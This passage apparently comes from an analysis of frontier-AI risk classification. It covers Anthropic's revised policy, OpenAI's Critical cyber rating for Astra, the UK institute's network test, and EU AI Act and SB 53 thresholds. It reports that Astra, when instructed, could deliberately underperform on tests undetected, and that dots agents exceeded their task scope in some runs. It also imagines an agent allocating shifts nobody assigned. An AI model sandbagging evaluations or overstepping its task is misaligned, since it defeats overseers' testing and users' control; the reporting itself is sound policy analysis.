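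Safeguards based on test scores come late, because by the time the scores show that progress has sped up, the research that caused it is over. This is a good reason to allow decisions based on forecasts, but outsiders can examine a forecast only if they have the data behind it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers know that the company expects to cross the threshold, but they can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion.

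Meeting the threshold doesn't stop development under the policy. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, to pursue ambitious security research, and to submit its reports to outside review. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The policy permits such a pause but requires one only in the two situations involving competitors.

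### Arguments over the rewrite

Anthropic's main defence is that its old policy made one company responsible for controlling a risk that depends on several. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, that developer loses influence and can do less safety research, and the least careful developers set the pace of development. Anthropic also argues that a list of controls written years ahead is too rigid. The 2023 policy had left the levels from ASL-4 upwards largely undefined because nobody knew what they should contain.

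Critics worry that a company can revise its limits as it approaches them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He would like companies to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, since a commitment is worth little if it binds only when the company agrees with it. His complaint is more about reliability than bad faith, as he also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as over the line even if it technically isn't.

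Anthropic's conduct since then only partly supports him. It revised the automated-research threshold as its models approached it. The July change also made the threshold harder to meet, although the company gave a reasoned argument for the change. But in November Anthropic declared the threshold met when it could have waited for firmer evidence. Doing so was less burdensome than it would have been under the old policy, because the consequences are now mostly plans and reports.

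The ambiguity of the tests justifies only some of the rewrite. It is a good reason to stop relying on tests chosen in advance, which Anthropic had already done in 2024. But it does little to justify dropping a promise to hold back, since uncertainty in May 2025 had led the company to add safeguards. Acting on a doubt has become more burdensome since then, because Anthropic says the ASL-3 safeguards were manageable but those for more capable models might be impossible for one company. The case for the rewrite therefore rests mainly on competition and the burden of safeguards, so someone could accept everything Anthropic says about the limits of testing and still object to the rewrite.

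The new approach also gives more weight to the company's own judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument for safety. It would prefer an outside body to decide, but for now its executives do. METR's reviews show that an outsider can be useful but may have to leave a lot out.

### OpenAI and the first Critical rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has two levels that matter here, High and Critical. In February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at that level.

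A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, a model in development, had done so well in tests over the previous few days that the company could not rule out that it had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Without waiting for a firmer finding, OpenAI restricted the model's network access, encrypted and guarded its files more closely, monitored it wherever it worked as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet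 the new security requirements.

By 1 September the company had decided that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two kinds of evidence, automated benchmarks and assessments led by experts. On one public benchmark Astra got a perfect score. OpenAI was concerned that its training data might have contained some of the answers, so it built a private version from flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the expert-led work, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. (OpenAI ran the benchmarks with special access to Astra's abilities, so the scores don't describe the product that most customers use.)

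Finding a flaw that nobody knew about is strong evidence that the model has the ability in question, because it can't have memorised the answer. The definition still leaves room for judgement. It refers to "many" critical systems and "all severity levels", but OpenAI's account gives details of only two kinds of software, so somebody had to decide that success there would carry over to other targets.

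OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a finding on cybersecurity, while Anthropic spent months on biology and got no clear answer. The difference probably has more to do with the subject than with the companies. Testers can let a model attack real software in a sealed environment and see whether the attack works, but they can't let anyone make a pathogen, so they have to rely on slow substitute tests.

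OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. A Critical rating doesn't forbid release, but it requires stronger safeguards during development and before launch, and OpenAI judged that it had met that requirement. The remaining uncertainty is about how well the safeguards work. In the company's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and account monitoring to catch the requests that the model doesn't refuse, about one in twelve in these tests.

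OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, also reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI had to instruct the model to do this, and it found Astra more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. But the 5% in the earlier example holds only if the model tries. If a capable model might fail on purpose, a failed test is weaker evidence that it is below the threshold, and better tools or more time won't fix that.

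### The AI Security Institute's test

Outside evidence on Astra's rating came three months later. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth.

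The institute considers the result evidence for rating both models Critical, mainly because it addresses the second condition, a complete attack on a well-protected target. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is especially useful because a test that a High model always fails and two Critical models always pass is much more informative than one that nearly every model passes. But the comparison covers only three related models from one company, so it doesn't establish how often a model just below the Critical threshold would succeed.

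The test conditions made the attacks easier than they would be outside the test. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. That was the right choice for measuring ability, since a refusal would have hidden it, but the result therefore doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released product. Twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence, but only for that network under those conditions.

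### Warning levels below the threshold

Google DeepMind tries to avoid close calls by testing for a lower level first. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework pairs its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, with early-warning tests. Each test has an alert threshold that a model should reach before it reaches the critical level. The alert is meant to go off if a model could reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so that there is still time to act. Google DeepMind then studies how close the model is and prepares a response. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for a cybersecurity level, and Google sped up its work on safeguards, though it judged that the model had not reached the level itself.

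Testing a model on a simpler version of a task makes it easier to rule out the full capability. A model that fails the simpler version very probably can't do the full task, even if the testers' elicitation was imperfect. The company also doesn't have to apply the most expensive safeguards at the first warning, as it might if "cannot rule out" were the only one.

The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to cover both the testers' mistakes and the improvement expected before the next tests, and nobody knows how to measure the required gap reliably. Anthropic's first policy included such a margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains from better algorithms. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Google DeepMind could set an alert threshold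 so high that a model can pass both levels between two rounds of tests, or so low that nearly every new model triggers the alert and the company again has to judge each one against the critical level.

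## Whether the tier attaches to the model, the product or the access setting

When OpenAI rates Astra as Critical, the rating has to apply to the model, the product or the access setting. The same weights can run behind a chat window, in an agent with a browser and other tools, or in a version that refuses fewer requests from approved security researchers. People can do much more with some of these than with others, so a tier that suits one may be too strict or too lenient for another.

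### What each scheme classifies

The AI Act classifies models and systems separately, so a company that builds its own model into its own product has to meet both sets of rules, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI rates the model, then decides for each launch whether the safeguards are good enough. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most capable models, also starts from the model but takes the company's revenue into account.

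| Form of the model | AI Act | OpenAI's framework | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used only inside the company | Model duties can apply | Rated; a Critical model needs safeguards during development | Covered if training was large enough |
| Chat product | A system with its own tier; model duties continue | Takes the model's rating | No separate tier |
| Agent with tools | A system with its own tier; still the same model | Takes the model's rating | No separate tier |
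| Version with fewer refusals for trusted users | Still the same model | Takes the model's rating; access controls count as safeguards | No separate tier |

Under the AI Act, an agent can be subject to duties that don't apply to a chat window, even when both run on the same model weights. According to Mayer Brown's summary, the Commission's July 2026 transparency guidelines require an agent to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting.

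The EU AI Act can apply to a model that a company keeps in-house, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume otherwise. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps engineers build the next model is harder to classify, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market.

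### Why OpenAI rated a less restricted version

Astra's published cyber results were obtained with special access under Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives approved defenders wider use of the model's hacking abilities. Ordinary customers get a version with more refusals and filters, and accounts that OpenAI considers risky get an even stricter one. In one set of safeguard tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the filters blocked 92% of exploit development and simulated attacks.

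OpenAI was right to rate the less restricted version. If it had rated the default product, the filters might have lowered the rating below Critical, and the company would no longer have needed the filters. The Commission avoids this circularity under the AI Act by not accepting safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk tier. Safeguards can also fail, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

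The disadvantage is that the rating gives customers little information about the product they are using. The rating also depends on which restrictions the testers removed. For two of its biology tests, OpenAI reports results from a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which is trained to answer requests that the released model would refuse. Scores from that version and from Daybreak Blue both describe Astra, but under different conditions.

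OpenAI rates models separately, even when they share a name. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both came out on 22 September, and OpenAI rated each High in cybersecurity after testing them separately. On a private test of attacks on recently disclosed flaws, Sol succeeded at most 5.5% of the time, compared with 31.5% for Astra. Eligible Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals from Sol and Luna, but this doesn't change either model's rating.

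### When a new product needs a new rating

On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card for a product called dots. Dots are always-on agents that run on Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work, follows up by text message, email or Slack, and often delegates to other agents.

OpenAI gave dots Astra's ratings, High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity, and referred readers to the original tests instead of reporting new capability tests. It did retest the product's behaviour and safeguards. In each of 100 runs of one test, an agent received 500 emails, 166 of them malicious, and none of the attacks succeeded. Another test gave the agents a series of related tasks during which their permissions changed. They exceeded the scope of a task, with moderate consequences, in 8.6% of cases when there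 were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten.

That increase is a good reason to test a product separately, because it depends on how long the agent keeps working as well as on the weights. Most other results were close to Astra's earlier ones, though. Severe misbehaviour in simulated workplaces was similarly rare in dots and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and extra working time made little difference to the model's ability to evade monitoring.

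Reusing the cybersecurity rating was reasonable because Critical is the highest level, so another test could not have raised it. Astra's biology rating, however, is High and could still rise. On a test of predicting whether altered virus shells would still package DNA, Astra scored 0.528 against an indicative Critical threshold of 0.600. On another, about how coronaviruses enter cells, it scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. More time and several agents working together might not close those gaps, but OpenAI reports no test of this. The appendix doesn't give a rating for AI self-improvement either, although that category seems especially relevant to an agent that works for long periods and delegates tasks.

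A company could reasonably keep a model's old rating if the original testers gave the model at least as much help as the new product does. It should test again if the product adds tools, working time or other agents that the testers left out. A company can sometimes skip a test for a weaker model too. OpenAI didn't run its Critical biology tests on Luna because Luna had done worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level test. That argument doesn't apply to the same model with more tools, time or agents.

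### The AI Act's compute threshold

The AI Act's trigger for general-purpose models doesn't change from product to product. The Act presumes that a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, the higher of the Act's two compute thresholds. The provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the weights. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed the threshold or will pass it, which can be before training ends.

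For many language models, a provider can estimate the count with a formula that the European Commission gives in its guidelines:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would take about 1.02×10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold.

The provider has to count toward the total the computing used for later fine-tuning and for generating private training data, including data it discarded. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%, so even this apparently exact trigger has borderline cases. A provider could in good faith report 9×10²⁴ floating-point operations, below the 10²⁵ threshold, when the true figure was 1.1×10²⁵.

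The presumption can be wrong in either direction. A provider whose model is above the line can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Commission compares a model with the best ones available at the time, so the standard rises as other models improve. A company could therefore get a new model out of the tier even if it was more capable than one that belonged there two years earlier. This keeps the tier focused on the leading developers, but a model that can help with cyberattacks can still do harm even if a competitor's model is better at them.

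### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original model took 3×10²⁵ operations to train. A third of that is 10²⁵, which happens to equal the systemic-risk threshold, so a modification using 9×10²⁴ operations would not make the company the provider.

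If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. The same change can then have a different result:

| What the modifier knows | Line for the modification | Result of a change using 9×10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| The original took 3×10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ | Does not become the provider |
| The figure is unknown; the model has systemic risk | About 3.3×10²⁴ | Becomes the provider |
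| The figure is unknown; the model has no systemic risk | About 3.3×10²² | Becomes the provider |

The low fallback threshold encourages modifiers to ask for the original figure, but it makes a company's duties depend on whether a supplier answers. The rule also handles successive changes poorly. Two unrelated companies could each add 9×10²⁴ operations to the model, one after the other, and neither would become the provider, although together they had added 60% to the original training compute.

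A modifier whose changes are extensive enough to trigger obligations usually has to document only those changes and the data it used. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the modified model is presumed to be in that tier too, so the modifier also has to notify the Commission and manage the risks.

The line doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that everything that provider does after the main training run counts as work on the same model. This has little effect on a provider that already has all the duties, since it must keep assessing systemic risks anyway. It matters more for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, whose providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies that deadline to a model's whole lifecycle, so the original provider can substantially improve an old model and keep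 the extra time. According to the law firm DLA Piper, a modifier that becomes the provider of a new model doesn't get the extension.

The Commission calls the one-third compute figure an indicative criterion for a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and concedes that few modifications currently reach it. DLA Piper thinks a change could be significant well below that figure, because it has seen fine-tuning with far less compute, and not much data, quickly make a material difference to a model's abilities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for this view, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, newer answers from the Commission's AI Office link a modifier's duties to the level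 of modification and its operational control over the resulting system. Until the Commission settles the difference, a modifier whose change uses little compute but has a large effect can't safely rely on the one-third figure alone.

### What the count misses

Distillation trains one model on another model's answers, which lets a developer transfer some of the benefits of an expensive training run without repeating it. The Commission's guidelines count the computing used to generate private training data, but not the computing used to train the model that generated it. DLA Piper reads them as requiring distilled versions to count the computing used to train the original model. This reading may make little difference when a provider distils its own model, since the Commission could consider both versions the same model. When a company distils someone else's model, however, the reading conflicts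 with the guidelines' exclusion of that computing.

In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a short training run can improve a model's performance in mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model, on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The original model solved 8 of 30 problems from a US mathematics competition, and the fine-tuned one solved 15. When the researchers made it reason for longer before answering, it solved 17.

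By the Commission's formulas, the fine-tuning took about 1.2×10¹⁹ operations, if the processors ran at half their peak speed. The original training took roughly 3.5×10²⁴. The fine-tuning therefore used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that the one-third rule would require. This case shows that compute can be a very poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's performance. It doesn't prove that a short fine-tune can create dangerous abilities, since 30 mathematics problems are a narrow test and the original model may have had much of the skill already.

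The final two problems came from extra reasoning at run time, which the Act's count leaves out because it covers only work done to improve a model before deployment. In cybersecurity, run-time computing can change which of two models scores higher. On SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in the software that runs code on web pages, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well when they produced similar amounts of text. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached 79.1% when it produced more, while GPT-6 Sol reached at most 66.3%. On ExploitGym, where models write working attacks, the newer model did better with similar amounts of text, but its highest score was 22.1%, compared with 30.3% for the older one. A regulator who compared only the models' training could not predict which would be more capable with a given amount of run-time computing.

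Tools and parallel agents can also raise performance without changing the model's weights. In July 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered about 25% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, without tools and about 39% with them. A version that ran several agents in parallel answered about 44%. Some of that gain may come from looking up information instead of reasoning better, but users benefit either way. Elsewhere in its guidelines, the Commission takes tools into account by asking providers who contest the systemic-risk presumption to describe the tools they expect the model to use.

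The count also depends on how models are combined. If a developer merges the weights of two models that each took 6×10²⁴ operations, the Commission adds the figures, and the merged model exceeds the threshold, at 1.2×10²⁵. If the developer keeps the models separate and has them work together by exchanging messages, neither exceeds it. The model tier has no category for such a pair, even though the pair might be more capable than the merged model.

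### Compute as a first screen

The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but defends its use because providers can estimate it fairly easily and one number reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data. Developers also plan their computing budgets in advance, so they can tell before training starts whether a model is likely to cross the threshold. A capability test can't provide that warning because there is nothing to test yet. A model also can't lower its measured training compute by deliberately performing badly, as it might lower its score on a capability test.

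These are good reasons to use compute to decide which models deserve closer attention, but not to classify models by compute alone. The Commission uses its lower threshold, 10²³ operations, this way to help identify general-purpose models. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train and can only transcribe speech exceeds this threshold, but the Commission excludes it because it isn't general.

At the higher threshold, the screen can miss capable models, because distillation, longer reasoning, tools and teamwork can all make a model more capable than its count suggests. A provider has no duty to notify the Commission of a model whose count is below the threshold, so somebody else has to notice it. The Act's scientific panel is one body that can raise an alert, but the Commission appointed its members only in June 2026. The panel was still working out the scope of its first tasks on 23 November,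 according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The threshold may also catch too many models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the whole Act. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, which the Commission needs to judge models below the threshold.

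Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change by April, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Neither the 10²⁵ threshold nor the one-third guideline appears to have changed by early December. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August, so mistakes in classification can now cost them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

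Raising the threshold would spare companies whose models are no longer close to the most advanced. Missed cases would also become more common, unless the Commission got better at finding capable models below the threshold. A higher threshold would therefore work best if the Commission also designated models more actively.

### SB 53's higher threshold

California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer. The model in the earlier example, at 3×10²⁵, is above the EU's threshold but well below California's, and the modification would bring it only to 3.9×10²⁵.

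Under SB 53, which has no one-third rule, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, enough of its own computing power to meet the 10²⁶ threshold. A small firm that fine-tunes a very large model therefore doesn't take on the original developer's duties, however much it changes what the model can do.

The heaviest duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. The threshold spares small developers the most expensive work, but revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a developer's model is. A new laboratory could train a model as capable as a large competitor's and have fewer duties.

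SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. An agent product like dots would raise the question of whether new tools and longer working time modify the model or only the software around it. SB 53 has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a model below the compute threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature would have to pass any change.

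## Classifying by use when a system has many uses

A general assistant can do both harmless and high-risk tasks with the same weights and chat window. A regulator can't tell from the model's training compute which kind a customer will ask for. For most uses in Annex III of the AI Act, a system is high-risk only if its provider intends it for that use, and the provider of a general assistant may have no particular use in mind.

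### Why intended purpose suits single-use products

Under Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act, the intended purpose a provider states for its system includes the specific context and conditions of use. The Act calls uses outside that purpose "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if the provider should still expect them.

Classifying by use works well for a product with one job. A company that sells software for marking school essays has to tell buyers what it is for, and that stated purpose puts the software in the education part of Annex III. The company also knows to test whether the marks are accurate for the subjects and age groups it names. It can do all this before release, when the European Commission expects it to classify the system.

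Products with similar abilities can also be classified differently because their purposes differ. In one of the Commission's examples, a system helps applicants adapt their CVs to a vacancy. It may affect who gets an interview, but it doesn't count as a recruitment use because the applicant runs it and the employer doesn't control it. A system that scores the same CVs for the employer is a recruitment use. The Commission also says that a tool for selecting tender offers isn't high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate an offer from a self-employed person.

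When a system has several purposes, one purpose listed in Annex III is enough to make it high-risk. A program that assesses the creditworthiness of companies is outside Annex III, but it becomes high-risk if the provider also intends it to assess private individuals, even if they are a small part of the business.

A general assistant is harder to classify because its provider could honestly describe it as suitable for any task involving text. That description names none of the listed uses but covers most of them. It also gives the provider little idea of what to test, since an assistant that summarises contracts accurately may still screen job applicants unfairly.

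### What the Commission expects a provider to exclude

In paragraph 11 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to describe each context in which they intend a system to work. Under paragraph 12, if a provider describes a system as broadly applicable without consistently limiting its application or excluding high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system is high-risk. This applies "in particular" where the uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do.

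The Commission looks at everything the provider has written, including contracts and usage policies, so a ban in the terms of service doesn't outweigh advertising that promotes the banned use. The effect is easiest to see with some invented assistants:

| How the provider presents the assistant | What it excludes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "For every team in your company" | Nothing | High-risk |
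| "For every team in your company", with a sales video in which it ranks applicants | Hiring, but only in the terms of service | High-risk |
| "For every team in your company" | Hiring, in every document; nothing about marking exams or other listed uses | Probably high-risk |
| "For every team in your company" | All the Annex III uses, in every document, with no examples that suggest them | Not high-risk |
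| "For translating and proofreading advertisements" | Nothing | Not high-risk |

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) warns that this may be hard to satisfy. Many providers advertise their assistants for personnel work, recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, all of which touch on areas in Annex III. Such a provider would have to change its sales material as well as its contract. The Article 6(3) filter would rarely help, since an assistant that can evaluate people is not limited to a narrow procedural task.

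The Commission wants limits that are clear, concrete and coherent across all materials, but paragraph 12 doesn't require the provider to make the assistant refuse the excluded tasks. A provider could therefore stay out of the high-risk tier by rewriting its documents without changing the product, even if some customers kept using it to rank applicants.

### Why a human reviewer doesn't change the purpose

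Providers of assistants often tell users to check the output before relying on it. As with the recruiter in the hiring pipeline, this check doesn't move the system out of the high-risk tier, because a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. If a reviewer were enough, a provider could escape all the other high-risk duties by meeting the one on human oversight.

A reviewer can help a provider qualify for the filter, but the European Commission counts a task as preparatory only if it supplies general information and does not evaluate the particular case.

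### Purpose or capability

BSA, the software trade group that opposed the Commission's treatment of components, also objects to paragraph 12. It argues that a general-purpose system can serve many purposes, so no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. If those uses count as intended, systems are classified by what they can do rather than what they are for, and the distinction between general-purpose and high-risk systems disappears. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses.

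BSA overstates what paragraph 12 requires, since the Commission asks providers to exclude uses in their materials, not to make them technically impossible. Deleting the sentence would also achieve little, because the preceding sentence contains the rule about broad presentation. The deletion might even broaden the rule, since the text would no longer suggest that the assistant has to be capable of the listed use.

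The Act itself contains better arguments for BSA's position. Article 3(12) refers to a use the provider has specified, and a provider that never mentions recruitment hasn't obviously specified it. The Act also places foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, so it is odd for the Commission to use foreseeability to bring a use within that purpose. And Article 25(1)(c), which covers systems that become high-risk when somebody changes their purpose, expressly includes general-purpose systems, so the lawmakers must have expected at least some of those to start outside the high-risk tier.

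The Commission's reading can accommodate that last point, because an assistant starts outside the high-risk category if its provider consistently excludes the listed uses. The reading's main advantage is that it stops providers from avoiding high-risk duties by describing a system's uses vaguely. Otherwise, a company that sold a CV-ranking tool would have all of those duties, while a competitor could sell the same ability as part of an assistant "for every team" and have none. The provider also chooses how to advertise the assistant and earns money from the personnel departments that buy it.

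This is convincing for a provider that seeks such customers, but less so for one that has not mentioned any listed use, because its system is then classified mainly by its abilities, much as BSA says. The Commission could meet the objection by requiring some evidence that the provider promotes or expects a listed use, not just that the assistant is capable of it.

Under the Commission's reading, the provider of a general assistant can accept the high-risk duties for the whole product, or exclude the listed uses everywhere and lose some sales. It could also exclude recruitment from the assistant and sell a separate recruiting product that meets the duties. Under BSA's reading, the provider would have no high-risk duties unless it specifically intended a listed use. A customer that used the assistant for a listed purpose would take on the duties instead, and might have to document the risks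 of a model it can't inspect.

According to the software vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, so paragraph 12 may still change.

### A recruiting tool built on a general assistant

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, examines what happens when the customer chooses how an AI system is used. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a research centre whose members include regulators and technology companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project or gave input, though he alone is responsible for the conclusions.

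In his clearest case, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system that is not high-risk and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each applicant. Under Article 25(1)(c), the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's intended purpose to one listed as high-risk.

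The company hasn't made technical changes to the chat system or trained anything, so the one-third compute rule for modified models doesn't apply. The company can still be the provider of a system, and it must complete a conformity assessment before using the tool.

The maker of the chat system then has to cooperate unless it clearly ruled out such a change. Schnurr finds it unclear what counts as ruling it out. A sentence in a contract might be enough, or the maker might also need technical safeguards.

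### A company assistant that personnel staff also use

In Schnurr's next case, a company licenses the same chat system as an assistant for all its employees. The HR staff still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it to systematically compare applicants' skills, experience and degrees. Nobody has built a recruiting tool, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether the company has changed the assistant's purpose.

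The fact that people do the final ranking doesn't settle the matter. The Commission's recruitment examples help more, although they describe whole systems and not single requests:

| What an employee asks for | Closest example in the draft | What the example suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A table of each applicant's past jobs, copied from the CVs | Displaying an unaltered employment history | May be outside the listed use |
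| A job description based on skills the manager has listed | Writing a description from a recruiter's list | Exempt |
| A job description for which the assistant decides what skills are necessary | Generating the required qualifications | High-risk |
| A five-line summary of each CV | None | Unclear, since the assistant decides what to leave out |
| An assessment of how well each applicant fits the job | Comparing a profile with the selection criteria | High-risk |

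The comparisons in Schnurr's case could belong in the first row or the last, depending on how an employee words the request. The same employee might make both kinds of request in one afternoon. But the tier applies to a system based on its purpose, and neither the Act nor the draft specifies how many such requests would change that purpose.

A decision by the company would be the best evidence that the assistant's use has changed. If managers tell staff to use the assistant to compare applicants, or give them a standard prompt for doing so, the company has adopted a new use much as if it had built a tool for it. One employee's experiment is hard to describe that way. Most cases will probably fall between these two because, as Schnurr points out, everyday habits can gradually lead a system to support a high-risk purpose without anyone deciding that it should.

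He warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of AI into providers, which would conflict with the Act's aim of proportionate rules. But under a high threshold, a company could let its staff do informally what would carry heavy duties if it bought a product for the purpose.

Whether the employer becomes the provider also depends on how the assistant's maker described it. Article 25(1)(c) applies only to a system that isn't already high-risk. If the maker advertised the assistant for every task and excluded nothing, paragraph 12 makes it high-risk from the start. The maker then has the provider's duties, and the employer is only a deployer using the assistant as intended. If the maker excluded recruitment in all its materials, the employer may become the provider and may get no help from the maker. DLA Piper's general view is that the user of a multi-purpose tool sets its purpose,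 which fits the second situation better than the first. An employer would have to study the maker's advertising to find out which situation applies.

Schnurr describes a similar problem at a university. Teaching staff ask the assistant for exam questions and sample solutions, then mark students' answers by hand against those solutions. If a sample solution contains a mistake, every student who answered correctly could lose marks, even though the solution looks like general information because it doesn't evaluate any particular student.

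### An agent that takes on a task nobody assigned

Article 25(1)(c) is least helpful when a system's own actions bring it into a listed use. In Schnurr's final variant, the maker adds planning and external tools to the chat system, and a company connects it to the company's internal systems. The resulting agent may take actions that contribute to a high-risk purpose even though no operator deployed it for that purpose.

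For example, a manager might ask an agent to arrange cover for two warehouse supervisors on leave. The agent reads the attendance records and performance reviews and gives the shifts to the workers it judges most reliable. Annex III lists systems intended to allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, so software built to do this would be high-risk. But the manager asked only for cover, and the agent's maker may never have thought about shift planning.

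Article 25(1)(c) applies only if somebody changes the system's intended purpose, and it is hard to say who did. The manager set a harmless goal. The company gave the agent access to the records, perhaps for a different reason. The maker supplied the ability to plan but didn't choose this task. Schnurr concludes that the article isn't well suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, and asks the Commission to explain how the maker and the company should share responsibility.

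Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, the agent is high-risk from the start if its maker sold it for general use without excluding the listed uses, and the maker is the provider. The rule on complex systems also covers agents, but only when their linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose, so it doesn't settle the other cases.

The gap is therefore largest for a maker that excluded the listed uses properly. A written exclusion can stop a careful customer from assigning such a task, but it may have no effect on what an agent does halfway through another one. In OpenAI's tests, its dots agents sometimes exceeded the scope of a task, more often in longer series of tasks. A maker that relies on an exclusion should arguably have to build it into the agent, for instance by making the agent stop and ask before it evaluates an employee. The company would still be responsible for which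 records it opened to the agent. The Commission could include such a rule in its planned guidelines on Article 25, but the current draft does not require it.

### The US test for software that advises doctors

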